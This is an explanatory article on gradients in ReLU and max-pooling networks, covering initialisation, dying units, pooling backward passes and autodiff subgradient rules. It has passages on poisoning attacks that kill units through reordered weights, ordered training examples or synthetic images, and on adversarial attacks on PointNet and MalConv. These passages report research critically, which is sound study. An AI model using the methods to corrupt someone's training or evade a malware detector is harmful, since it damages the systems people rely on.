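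Croce and colleagues use this distance to prove robustness. Inside the region the network is a linear classifier, so they can calculate the exact distance to the nearest point where its answer would change. If that point lies inside the region, it gives the smallest adversarial change for the whole network. If it lies outside, the answer can't change before the edge, so the distance to the edge is a lower limit on the size of any adversarial change. They found the regions of ordinarily trained networks too small for useful guarantees, so they added a training penalty that pushes the edges away from the training images. They could then calculate the exact smallest adversarial change for some of the test images, up to 99% of them on one dataset.

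### Why the initial weights need a factor of 2

Before training, engineers set the weights to random numbers. If these are too small, the backward signal shrinks at every layer and the early layers barely learn. If they are too large, it explodes. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the right size for the weights in ReLU networks.

Consider a convolution at stride 1 with filters of width $k$ and $d$ output channels. Away from the borders, each input value feeds $\hat n = k^2 d$ outputs, each through a different weight. The signal it receives is

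$$\delta_{\text{in}} = \sum_{r=1}^{\hat n} w_r\, m_r\, \delta_r$$

Let the weights be independent of one another and of the signals, with mean zero and variance $v$. When we square the sum and average, the cross terms vanish, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\text{in}}^2] = \hat n \, v \; \mathbb{E}[m^2 \delta^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \hat n \, v \; \mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$$

The factor of $\frac{1}{2}$ in $\frac{1}{2}\hat n v$ comes from the ReLU mask. With weights drawn symmetrically around zero and no bias, a pre-activation is as likely to be negative as positive, so ReLU removes half of the squared signal on average. To keep the signal the same size from layer to layer, $\frac{1}{2}\hat n v$ must equal 1, so the weights should have variance $v = 2/\hat n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/\hat n}$.

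The forward pass gives nearly the same condition, because ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves its mean square. The only difference is that the formula counts input channels rather than output channels. He et al. showed that satisfying either condition is enough, because the mismatch between them doesn't grow with depth in common designs.

The older "Xavier" rule assumed linear activations and had no factor of 2. With ReLU, the typical size of the signal therefore falls by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ per layer, or about 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. When He and colleagues trained 22-layer networks, both rules worked, though theirs started to reduce the error sooner. At 30 layers, the network learned with their rule but not with Xavier. Even so, the 30-layer network's error on ImageNet was 38.56%, higher than the 33.82% of a 14-layer network.

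The same calculation explains an earlier failure. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, a common choice at the time, the signal reaching the second convolution of one ten-convolution VGG network would be about 1/17,000 of its size under the new rule.

The assumption that half the units are on holds only at the start of training. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained variants of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that, in layers without shortcuts, units were generally on less than half the time by the end of training, and that this share tended to fall towards the output. Guo and colleagues also note that the masks in the later layers of a ResNet can be very sparse. A shortcut reduces the loss of signal. For a block that computes $z + W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 z)$, the derivative is the identity matrix plus $W_2 D W_1$, so the signal still passes through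 the identity term even if every unit is off.

### How one update can kill a unit

Suppose a first-layer unit has two input pixels, weights $(0.5, 0.3)$ and a bias of 0.1. For the image $(1, 0.5)$, its pre-activation is 0.75, so it is on. If the backward signal at its output is 2, the weight gradient is $2 \times (1, 0.5) = (2, 1)$ and the bias gradient is 2.

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, the weights become $(0.48, 0.29)$ and the bias 0.08, and the pre-activation drops slightly to 0.705. With a rate of 0.5, the weights become $(-0.5, -0.2)$ and the bias −0.9. Since pixels lie between 0 and 1, the pre-activation is at most −0.9 for any image, so the mask is zero, and so are the gradients for both weights and the bias. The loss may be much higher than it would be with the unit on, but the gradient doesn't reflect that, because a small change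 to the weights leaves the output at zero.

This unit is permanently dead because its inputs are pixels, which training can't change. A dead unit in a later layer may turn on again if training changes the inputs it gets from the layer below. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, distinguish tentative from permanent death, and call a network trainable if it has few enough permanently dead units for its task. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), units are often dead during individual optimisation steps but rarely stay dead for the whole of training. The usual advice, also given in Google's *best practices* for training networks, is to lower the learning rate.

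A whole network can also be dead from the start. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, call such a network "born dead". With symmetric random weights, each unit is off for a given input with a probability of one half, so all $N$ units in a layer are off with probability $2^{-N}$. Once a whole layer is off, the output no longer depends on the input. For a network of $L$ layers, Lu and colleagues prove that the probability of being born dead is at most

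$$1 - \big(1 - 2^{-N}\big)^{L-1}$$

For ten layers of width 2, this is 92%. They trained such a network 1,000 times to reproduce $|x|$, which two units can represent exactly, and in more than 90% of the runs the trained network's output was constant. In their simulations, the probability that a ten-layer network was born dead was about 60% at width 3, more than 10% at width 5 and less than 1% at width 10. At any fixed width, this probability approaches 1 as the network gets deeper.

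Lu and colleagues prove that training a born-dead network with any version of gradient descent only finds the best constant output, which is the average of the targets if the loss is the squared error. To make born-dead networks less likely, they draw one randomly chosen weight or bias of each unit from a distribution of positive numbers. This lowers their upper bound on the probability that a network is born dead, although a deep enough network still dies. They add that the problem is rare in practice because the networks people use are wide enough.

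### Turning dead units into an attack

An attacker who can interfere with training might try to kill ReLU units on purpose. This attack works through weight gradients and aims to make the model worse in general, whereas an adversarial image exploits the input gradient of a trained model.

Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, turned ReLU units off by reordering the initial weights. In one layer, they moved the smallest weights, mostly negative, into the rows that feed half of the units, so those units are likely to be off when the inputs are positive. In the next layer, they assigned the large positive weights to inputs from the off units and the negative weights to inputs from the units still on. Most of the second layer then turned off too. Because the weights are only reordered, their mean and variance look normal. A milder version,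 which left some units working, limited accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) to 50%, compared with the normal figure of above 98%. On CIFAR, accuracy dropped from 65% to 50%. But the attacker has to control the weights before training.

*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims for a similar effect through the training data alone. The attacker knows the model, the loss and the training set, as an insider or a compromised training service might. In the weaker version, the attacker can change only the order of the examples. The algorithm builds a short opening sequence one example at a time. For every remaining candidate in a pool of 5,000, it restores the starting weights, trains on the sequence so far plus that candidate, and sums the target layer's weights. It then adds the candidate with the lowest sum to the sequence, because lower weights tend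 to make pre-activations negative. Building a sequence of 100 examples takes about 25 million single-example updates.

The attacked network was a fully connected ReLU network trained on MNIST for five epochs (passes through the training set). The table gives its accuracy on test images.

| Examples the attacker ordered, out of 60,000 | After one epoch | After five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 95.93% |
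| 20 | 93.02% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 95.04% |

The largest loss after five epochs is 0.89 percentage points. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, with the same random seed, and 50 ordered examples did less damage than 20. Differences this small could be partly due to chance.

In the stronger version, the attacker adds synthetic images and the victim shuffles the whole training set. Li and colleagues first put a separate copy of the network into a bad state, using either a 75-example sequence or Grosse and colleagues' reordered weights. They then used gradient inversion, a technique developed to reconstruct private training images from shared gradients. This technique adjusts a synthetic image until its weight gradient points in nearly the same direction as a reference gradient for one digit, computed on the damaged copy. The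 attacker labels the image as that digit and adds it to the training set of a fresh network.

Adding 200 such images, 0.33% of the original set, did much more harm than reordering. When the damaged copy came from the 75-example sequence, accuracy after five epochs was about 86–88% for nine of the ten digits the attacker could use as the label, against about 96% without poisoning. When the label was 9, accuracy stayed near normal throughout. With the reordered weights, accuracy ended around 87% for eight of the ten labels, recovered for the 9, and climbed back to about 94–95% for the 6 in the last epoch. Adding 200 images for every digit, 2,000 in all, did less lasting damage than adding 200 for a single digit. Accuracy returned to about normal by the third epoch with one method and by the fourth with the other.

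It's not clear that dead units caused these losses, because Li and colleagues didn't count how many units were off. They report only overall accuracy, and a network that misread one of the ten digits almost every time would also lose roughly nine or ten points. They also leave open whether the poisoned networks would recover with longer training. They suggest three defences (checking the order of examples, monitoring activations and screening for poisoned images) but tested none of them.

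They didn't test convolutional networks either. I expect them to be harder to attack this way, because a channel dies only if its filter gives a negative value at every position in every training image.

### Activations that never fully block the signal

Li and colleagues suggest testing leaky ReLU as an alternative. It multiplies negative pre-activations by a small slope $a$, often 0.01, so an off unit still passes on some of its signal. Other activations replace ReLU's sharp corner with a curve. In the table, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the normal density. The last three columns give the derivative at three pre-activations.

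| Activation | Function | Derivative | $z=-3$ | $z=-1$ | $z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 1 if $z>0$, 0 if $z<0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, $a = 0.01$ | $\max(az, z)$ | 1 if $z>0$, $a$ if $z<0$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Softplus | $\log(1+e^z)$ | $\sigma(z)$ | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z)\big(1 + z(1-\sigma(z))\big)$ | −0.088 | 0.072 | 0.928 |
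| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | $\Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z)$ | −0.012 | −0.083 | 1.083 |

Leaky ReLU is still piecewise linear, so a network that uses it still has linear regions. With a slope of 0.01, a path through three off units carries only a millionth of the signal. He and colleagues let training choose the slope for each channel instead. In a 14-layer network, the average slope was about 0.6 in the first layer and mostly between 0.07 and 0.32 in the later ones, and the error on ImageNet fell from 33.82% to 32.64%.

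Softplus with a sharpness parameter $\beta$ is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$. As $\beta$ grows, the function approaches ReLU and its derivative, $\sigma(\beta z)$, approaches ReLU's zero-or-one mask.

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) derives GELU from a random mask. If a unit multiplies its pre-activation by 1 with probability $\Phi(z)$ and by 0 otherwise, its average output is $z\,\Phi(z)$. The derivative is $\Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z)$, where the second term appears because the probability itself changes with $z$. That term makes the derivative negative below about −0.75, so a GELU unit there reverses the sign of the gradient it passes back. The derivative ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13, with the extremes at $z = \pm\sqrt 2$. SiLU, a close relative of GELU, also has a negative derivative below about −1.28. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation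 functions, gives $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$ as an approximation to GELU.

ReLU remains a common default in convolutional networks, according to *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026). GELU is widespread in transformers, including the Vision Transformer, and the convolutional network ConvNeXt also uses it. EfficientNet uses SiLU. GELU and SiLU are smooth, so the input gradient changes gradually as the image changes, which is one reason researchers have tried them in adversarial training.

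## Where does max-pooling send the gradient?

A max-pooling window outputs its largest value. If that value rises by 0.01, the output rises by 0.01. If any other value in the window rises by 0.01, the output stays the same, as long as the largest value remains the largest. For a window with values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and output $y = \max_i x_i$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \text{ is the largest value} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

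The position with the largest value, called the winner, receives the window's whole backward signal, and the other positions receive zero. If two values tie for the largest, the derivative doesn't exist, so the software needs a rule for assigning the signal.

ReLU's derivative gives the same result, because $\max(a, b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. If $a$ is larger, the ReLU is on and passes back a derivative of 1 to $a$ and −1 to $b$. The separate $b$ term adds 1, so the total derivative for $b$ is zero. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* uses repeated pairwise maxima to compute the maximum of $d$ values in $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ ReLU layers, so a 2 by 2 window takes two layers. Unlike ReLU's mask, which depends only on a unit's own pre-activation, max-pooling's mask depends on the other values in the window, so a unit with a value of 5 passes nothing back if another value in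 its window is 9.

### Storing the winners and writing back the signals

In the forward pass, the program stores the position of each window's maximum. In the backward pass, it creates a grid of zeros the size of the layer's input and adds each window's gradient at the stored position. *Symbolic Tensor Neural Networks for Digital Media* (2018) gives the whole backward pass as a one-line loop. The PyTorch library works this way too, according to a reply in its forum thread *What is the backward function for a max pooling layer?* The library keeps a separate set of positions for every image in a batch, because the positions differ between images.

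Here is an example with 2 by 2 windows at stride 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 & 7 \\ 4 & 5 & 8 & 0 \\ 6 & 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 9 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 8 \\ 6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the backward signals for the four outputs are 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the layer below receives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.2 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 & -0.2 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

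Lin writes the max-pooling layer as a matrix with one row per window, one column per input position, and a single 1 in each row at the position of that window's maximum. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transpose of this matrix. Unlike a convolution's matrix, this one changes whenever the position of a window's maximum changes.

The program has to add signals rather than overwrite them because windows can overlap. Take the row $(1, 2, 6, 3, 4)$ with windows of width 3 at stride 2. The first window covers 1, 2 and 6, and the second covers 6, 3 and 4, so 6 is the maximum of both. If the two windows send back signals of 0.5 and −0.2, the position of the 6 receives 0.3. Signals of equal size and opposite sign cancel completely.

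Max-pooling sends each window's gradient to a single position, so the number of positions that receive a gradient can't exceed the number of windows. With 2 by 2 windows at stride 2, there is one window for every four positions, so at least three quarters of the positions receive no gradient. The share is higher if some windows have a gradient of zero. The 3 by 3 windows at stride 2 in a ResNet also leave at least three quarters without a gradient, and usually more, because one large value can be the maximum in up to four windows.

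### Swapping ReLU and max-pooling

ReLU usually comes before max-pooling, but the order makes no difference to the output:

$$\max\big(\max(x_1, 0), \dots, \max(x_n, 0)\big) = \max\big(\max(x_1, \dots, x_n),\, 0\big)$$

ReLU and max-pooling give the same output and the same gradient in either order. The output is the largest value in the window if any value is positive, and zero otherwise. A positive maximum receives the whole gradient, and a window with only negative values passes none back, whichever position the program stores as the maximum.

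Pooling before ReLU takes fewer operations. For a window of $m$ values, *Popcorn* (2021) counts $m$ comparisons instead of $2m - 1$, so four instead of seven for a 2 by 2 window. *FALCON* (2018) reports 75% fewer ReLU operations. Both are methods for running a network on private data without revealing the data to the server, a setting in which each comparison is slow.

The swap also saves memory in the backward pass. Lin points out that a program can apply the ReLU mask using only the signs of the pooled outputs, before sending the signal to the winners, so it doesn't have to store the larger grid of pre-activations.

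The trick works for any activation that never decreases as its input grows, such as leaky ReLU or softplus. It fails for GELU and SiLU, which fall below zero and then rise as the input grows. For the pre-activations −0.5 and −3, GELU gives −0.154 and −0.004. Max-pooling these outputs gives −0.004, while pooling first and then applying GELU gives −0.154.

### Other ways to pool

Average-pooling divides the signal equally among the positions in a window. Other methods fall between max-pooling and average-pooling. The table gives the backward formula for five of them and the derivatives for the top-left window in the example above, whose values are 3, 2, 4 and 5. The softmax formulas come from *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018).

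| Pooling | Output $y$ | Derivative for $x_i$ | Derivatives at 3, 2, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $\max_i x_i$ | 1 for the winner, 0 for the rest | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j$ | $\frac{1}{n}$ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| $L_p$, with $p = 3$ | $\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^p\big)^{1/p}$ | $\frac{1}{n}\, y^{1-p}\, x_i^{p-1}$ | 0.15, 0.07, 0.27, 0.43 |
| Linear softmax | $\sum_j x_j^2 \,/ \sum_j x_j$ | $(2x_i - y)\,/ \sum_j x_j$ | 0.15, 0.01, 0.30, 0.44 |
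| Exponential softmax | $\sum_j x_j e^{x_j} / \sum_j e^{x_j}$ | $(1 - y + x_i)\, e^{x_i} / \sum_j e^{x_j}$ | −0.04, −0.05, 0.12, 0.97 |

$L_p$ pooling, also called generalised-mean pooling, requires nonnegative values. If $S$ is the average of the $x_j^p$, then $y = S^{1/p}$, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to $x_i$ as $\frac{1}{p} S^{1/p - 1} \cdot \frac{p}{n} x_i^{p-1}$. Since $S = y^p$, this simplifies to the formula in the table. $L_p$ pooling is the same as average-pooling at $p = 1$ and approaches max-pooling as $p$ grows. *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation* (2017) learned $p$ during training for a VGG network and got 2.92. If every value in a window is close to zero, the factor $y^{1-p}$ becomes huge, so *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds a small constant to keep the gradient finite.

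In *Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool*, Stergiou, Poppe and Kalliatakis (2021) replaced the pooling layers of image classifiers with exponential softmax pooling. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.81 to 1.51 percentage points in all eleven networks they trained from scratch. The softmax weights change with the values, so the exact derivative is negative for any value more than 1 below the output. In the example, raising the 2 slightly would lower the output, because it would shift weight away from the 5. The paper describes the gradient as proportional to the softmax weights, which are all positive, but that is true only if one treats the weights as constants.

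### What a filter learns from

When max-pooling follows a convolution, the gradient at the convolution's output is zero except at the positions that held the maximum in their pooling window, so training updates each filter using only the input patches that produced those maxima.

In the digit classifier, a 3 by 3 filter has 676 positions, and 2 by 2 pooling divides them into 169 windows. At most 169 patches contribute to the filter's gradient for one image. The other 507 contribute nothing, even if their activations were just below their window's maximum. The filter uses the same weights everywhere, so an update still changes its response to those 507 patches, but they had no influence on the update's direction. With average-pooling, every patch whose unit was on would contribute, each with a quarter of its window's gradient.

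The effect on learning is easiest to see when one pooling window covers the whole input. Wang and colleagues trained networks to find sounds, such as a passing bus, in ten-second recordings. The labels gave which sounds occurred but not when. The network estimated a probability for each tenth of a second, and a pooling function combined them into one probability for the recording. With max-pooling, only one moment per recording received a gradient, so training did little to teach the network to detect the sound at other moments. The network found 27.7% of the one-second segments that contained a sound, compared with 48.5% with average-pooling.

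Average-pooling instead raised the probability at every moment of a recording, including the silent ones, and produced 3,758 false detections against 1,253 for max-pooling. Linear softmax pooling had the best balance of missed and false detections. Its derivative is positive only for probabilities above half the pooled output, so in a recording that contains the sound, training raises those probabilities and lowers smaller ones.

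### Global max-pooling and critical points

Global max-pooling uses one window for the whole grid, so each channel sends its signal to a single position. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) uses it to classify point clouds, which are lists of points on the surface of an object, such as those a laser scanner records. The same small network computes $K$ values for each point separately. Global max-pooling then takes the maximum of each value over all points, and a few more layers predict the class from these $K$ maxima.

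The points that win at least one channel are the critical points. Qi and colleagues prove that there are at most $K$ of them and that they alone determine the output, so removing any other point changes nothing. Adding a point also changes nothing if none of its $K$ values exceeds the current maximum in its channel. In the tests, objects had 1,024 points and $K$ was also 1,024, so this limit alone would allow every point to be critical. The guarantee is useful only because many points win several channels and others win none.

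PointNet coped well with missing data. When Qi and colleagues removed half the points, its accuracy dropped by 3.8 percentage points if they chose the points at random, and by 2.4 if they kept the remaining points spread out. A network that first converts the points into a three-dimensional grid dropped from 86.3% to 46.0%. PointNet also classified objects more accurately with max-pooling (87.1%) than with average-pooling (83.8%).

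None of this protects against an attacker who moves the critical points, or adds new points that become the maximum in some channels. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attacked PointNet using the network's own gradients. They tried to make the network classify each of 250 objects as each of nine other classes. Shifting the existing points slightly worked in all 2,250 cases.

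Adding points also worked every time, with an average of 51 or 88 new points, depending on how the attack measured distance from the original object. A new point that is not the maximum in any channel has zero gradient, which gives the attack no direction to move it. Xiang and colleagues therefore placed the new points at the positions of critical points, where changes are more likely to affect the prediction, and then used the gradient to shift them.

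Xiang and colleagues tested the altered clouds on a PointNet trained from different initial weights, and the shifted and added points fooled it only 5.5% to 7.8% of the time. They suggest that global max-pooling partly explains this robustness, but a low transfer rate is weak evidence of robustness, because the white-box attacks succeeded so easily.

Other attacks confirm that the critical points matter. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) reports successful attacks based on them. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) searched for the fewest points an attacker needs to change, without singling out the critical ones in advance. About half of the points it chose were critical, and about 80% were critical or very close to a critical point. The match is imperfect partly because a point can win a channel that the layers after the pooling give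 little weight. For this reason, *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021) ranks points by their effect on the final output instead of taking the critical points from the pooling layer.

### Training on very long files

Global max-pooling also allows training on inputs that would otherwise not fit in memory. MalConv, introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), reads a program file byte by byte and predicts whether it is malicious. It applies 128 channels of convolution, with filters 512 bytes wide that move 512 bytes at a time, followed by global max-pooling. Average-pooling performed worse because many informative features occur only once in a file, and averaging over millions of bytes dilutes them.

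The original MalConv needed 128 GB of graphics memory to train, even though it read only the first 2 MB of each file, because backpropagation stored the values at every position. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, noticed that only 128 positions, one per channel, ever receive a signal. They split the forward pass into two parts:

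1. The program goes through the file in overlapping chunks without storing anything for the backward pass. For each channel, it keeps only the highest value so far and its position.
2. It cuts out the stretch of bytes around each winner, joins these stretches into a short sequence, and runs the network on that sequence as usual, with a backward pass.

The short sequence has at most 128 × 512 = 65,536 bytes, however long the file is. The longest file in the dataset had 271 million bytes, about 4,100 times as many. Memory use fell from 128 GB to 1.1 GB, and the time for one pass through the training set fell from 21.5 hours to 70 minutes.

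Joining the stretches could in theory create a new pattern where they meet that scores higher than the true maximum. Raff and colleagues never saw this happen, and running the convolution on each stretch separately would prevent it. The same idea helps little with ordinary 2 by 2 pooling, because a quarter of the positions still receive a gradient and storing their indices uses up much of the saving. It doesn't help with average-pooling, where every position needs a gradient. Raff and colleagues estimated that training with average-pooling by recomputing values instead of storing them would take about five months, even with files cut off at 2 MB.

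Reading whole files instead of only the first 2 MB barely changed MalConv's accuracy (91.14%, compared with 91.27% before), but it stopped attackers from evading detection simply by placing malicious code after the first 2 MB.

### What can an attacker change?

A zero gradient at a losing position means that a small enough change there has no effect on the output, but a larger change can have one. In the window with values 3, 2, 4 and 5, raising the 4 by 0.9 leaves the output at 5, but raising it by 1.5 makes it the winner and lifts the output to 5.5. How large a change an attacker needs to switch the winner therefore depends on the gap between the winner and the runner-up.

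The gradient can also overstate the effect of changing the winner. If the attacker lowers the 5 by 2, the output should fall to 3 according to the gradient, but it falls only to 4 because the 4 becomes the new winner. An attack that recomputes the gradient at each step can then lower the new winner. Raising the output is simpler, since any increase in the 5 passes through in full.

Max-pooling gives zero gradient to every value in a window except the largest, the winner. An attacker on an image classifier changes the pixels, and these zeros rarely reach them. The winner of a 2 by 2 window is at most one row and one column from every other position, so if the layer below is a convolution with 3 by 3 filters at stride 1, the filter copy at the winner covers all four positions and sends gradient to each. This happens in every channel, often with different winners. As a result, three quarters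 of the values entering the pooling layer can have zero gradient while almost every pixel has a nonzero one.

In PointNet and MalConv, by contrast, no layer between the input and the pooling layer spreads the gradient. PointNet processes each point separately, so in its basic form a point that wins no channel has an input gradient of exactly zero. MalConv's filters don't overlap, so at most 65,536 bytes of a file have any gradient, about 3% of a 2 MB file. An attacker relying only on the gradient would ignore the rest, although a new byte sequence there could still win a channel with a strong enough response.

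### How common is max-pooling now?

Max-pooling has become less common in image classifiers. According to *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, the early networks AlexNet and VGG have several max-pooling layers, many ResNets have one, and MobileNetV3 has none. A later version of the paper, *Benefits of Max Pooling in Neural Networks*, says modern vision networks typically have few or no max-pooling operations. Networks often use strided convolutions to shrink feature maps instead, as does the new classifier in *Evaluation of Convolutional Neural Network For Image Classification* (2026), which also uses average-pooling before its last layer. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still calls max-pooling an integral part of most convolutional architectures.

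Research on attacks still often uses older networks, so the max-pooling rule affects many published results. For example, in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) made their adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and replaced the derivative of its max-pooling layer with softmax weights in the backward pass only.

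## What does a program return where no derivative exists?

ReLU has no derivative at zero, and max-pooling has none where inputs tie for the maximum, so the software needs a fixed rule for what to return at those points. The usual rules are reasonable for a single layer, but combining several of them with the chain rule can give a wrong derivative, even when the program computes $f(x) = x$.

### Subgradients

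At a corner, mathematicians replace the single slope with a set of slopes. This is simplest for a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In the lecture slides by Royer, *Optimization for ML*, a vector $g$ is a subgradient of a convex function $f$ at $w$ if

$$f(z) \ge f(w) + g^\top (z - w) \quad \text{for every } z$$

A subgradient of a convex function $f$ at a point is a slope $g$ such that the line or plane with slope $g$ touching the graph at that point never rises above the graph. Where $f$ has a gradient, the gradient is the only subgradient.

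For ReLU at zero, the condition becomes $\max(0, z) \ge gz$. Positive values of $z$ require $g \le 1$ and negative values require $g \ge 0$, so every slope from 0 to 1 is a subgradient. For a pooling window with values 5, 5, 2 and 4, the subgradients are all the vectors that divide a total of 1 between the two fives, such as $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ or $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$.

The loss of a network is rarely convex, so the inequality above usually fails somewhere. The Clarke subdifferential extends the idea to nonconvex functions. It contains the limits of the gradients at nearby differentiable points as those points approach the corner, plus all weighted averages of these limits. For ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set again contains every slope from 0 to 1.

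### The rules in common libraries

JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow all use 0 as the slope of ReLU at zero. The documentation of JAX, Google's numerical library, gives this value and links to a paper on the consequences of the choice, *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues, 2021). *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (Kakade and Lee, 2018) reports the same value for PyTorch and TensorFlow.

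This choice follows a general rule in PyTorch's documentation page *Autograd mechanics*. Where a function is convex around a corner, the program should return the function's shortest subgradient, because that gives the direction of steepest descent. The shortest subgradient is 0 for ReLU and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the maximum of two tied values.

Splitting the gradient between tied values can help gradient descent lower their maximum. Suppose two values both equal 1 and the step size is 0.1. With the gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$, both fall to 0.95, and so does the maximum. With $(1, 0)$, the first falls to 0.9 and the maximum stays at 1.

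In practice the principle is only guidance. In the forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*, a user who had read the source code concluded that PyTorch's developers write each derivative case by case. Functions that compute the same maximum can therefore return different gradients.

| Function | Derivatives when two values tie |
|---|---|
| PyTorch: `amax`, `maximum`, and `max` over all values | 0.5, 0.5 |
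| PyTorch: `max` over one axis | 1 for the position it returns, 0 for the other |
| PyTorch: max-pooling layer | 1, 0 |
| Python's built-in `max`, on a PyTorch tensor | 1, 0 |
| PaddlePaddle: `amax` | 0.5, 0.5 |
| PaddlePaddle: `max` | 1, 1 |

These rules come from the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.amax* and PaddlePaddle's *amax*, and from the forum threads *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions* and *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*. For pooling layers, *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) describes picking the first of several equal maxima as the standard implementation.

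PyTorch's `max` over one axis returns both the maximum and its position. According to a reply in *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, this is why the gradient goes only to that position. Max-pooling works similarly, since the layer stores one position per window.

The gradient in the last row of the table, $(1, 1)$, isn't a subgradient. Raising both tied values by 0.01 raises the maximum by 0.01, but this gradient predicts a rise of 0.02.

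### How the chain rule goes wrong

A valid subgradient at every layer doesn't guarantee a valid result for the whole network. Boustany gives this example:

$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The function $f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)/3$ equals $2x$ for positive $x$ and $x/3$ for negative $x$, so the valid slopes at zero run from 1/3 to 2. If the program uses the slope $s$ for ReLU at zero, the chain rule gives $2s + s/3 = 7s/3$. The usual choice, $s = 0$, gives 0, and $s = 1$ gives 7/3, both outside the valid range. With a slope of 0, gradient descent would stop at $x = 0$, although the function is increasing there.

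The error occurs because the program treats both ReLUs as off at zero, a combination of masks that no input on either side produces. Just to the right of zero, only the first ReLU is on, and just to the left, only the second is.

Kakade and Lee show that a program can return the wrong derivative even where one exists. The function $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so its slope at zero is 1. The chain rule gives $2s$, where $s$ is the value the program uses for ReLU's slope at zero, and both PyTorch and TensorFlow returned 0. Writing $x$ as $10x - 9\big(\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)\big)$ made them return 10.

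Setting $s$ to 1/2 would fix both cases, but no fixed slope is right for every program. For example, $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x)) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ also equals $x$, but the chain rule gives its derivative at 0 as $s^2 + s$. For positive $s$, this is 1 only when $s = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2$, or about 0.618.

Kakade and Lee choose all the masks together. Their algorithm picks a random direction and evaluates every branch as if the input had moved an infinitesimal distance that way. In Boustany's example, a step to the right gives a slope of 2 and a step to the left gives 1/3, both of which are valid. Kakade and Lee prove that the algorithm returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential with probability 1, using at most six times the computation needed for the function itself, close to the factor of five for polynomials.

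The proof requires that the branch each library function takes near a corner can be determined from first derivatives. A ReLU that tests whether $x \ge 0$ meets this condition. One that tests whether $x^3 \ge 0$ gives the same outputs but fails the condition, because the derivative of $x^3$ is zero at $x = 0$.

Kakade and Lee acknowledge the common view that points without a derivative are too rare to harm training. They reply that people could once have said the same of degenerate systems of equations in numerical linear algebra, where handling rare cases carefully turned out to matter.

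### Why the errors almost never occur in exact arithmetic

A theorem supports the common view. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, consider functions that a program builds from simple pieces such as ReLU, maxima, polynomials and exponentials. For such a function of $p$ numbers, such as the loss as a function of a network's $p$ weights, they prove that backpropagation returns the true gradient everywhere except on a finite number of smooth surfaces with at most $p - 1$ dimensions. These surfaces have measure zero. With two weights, for example, they are curves and points in a plane, which have no area, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing on one. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* reached a similar result.

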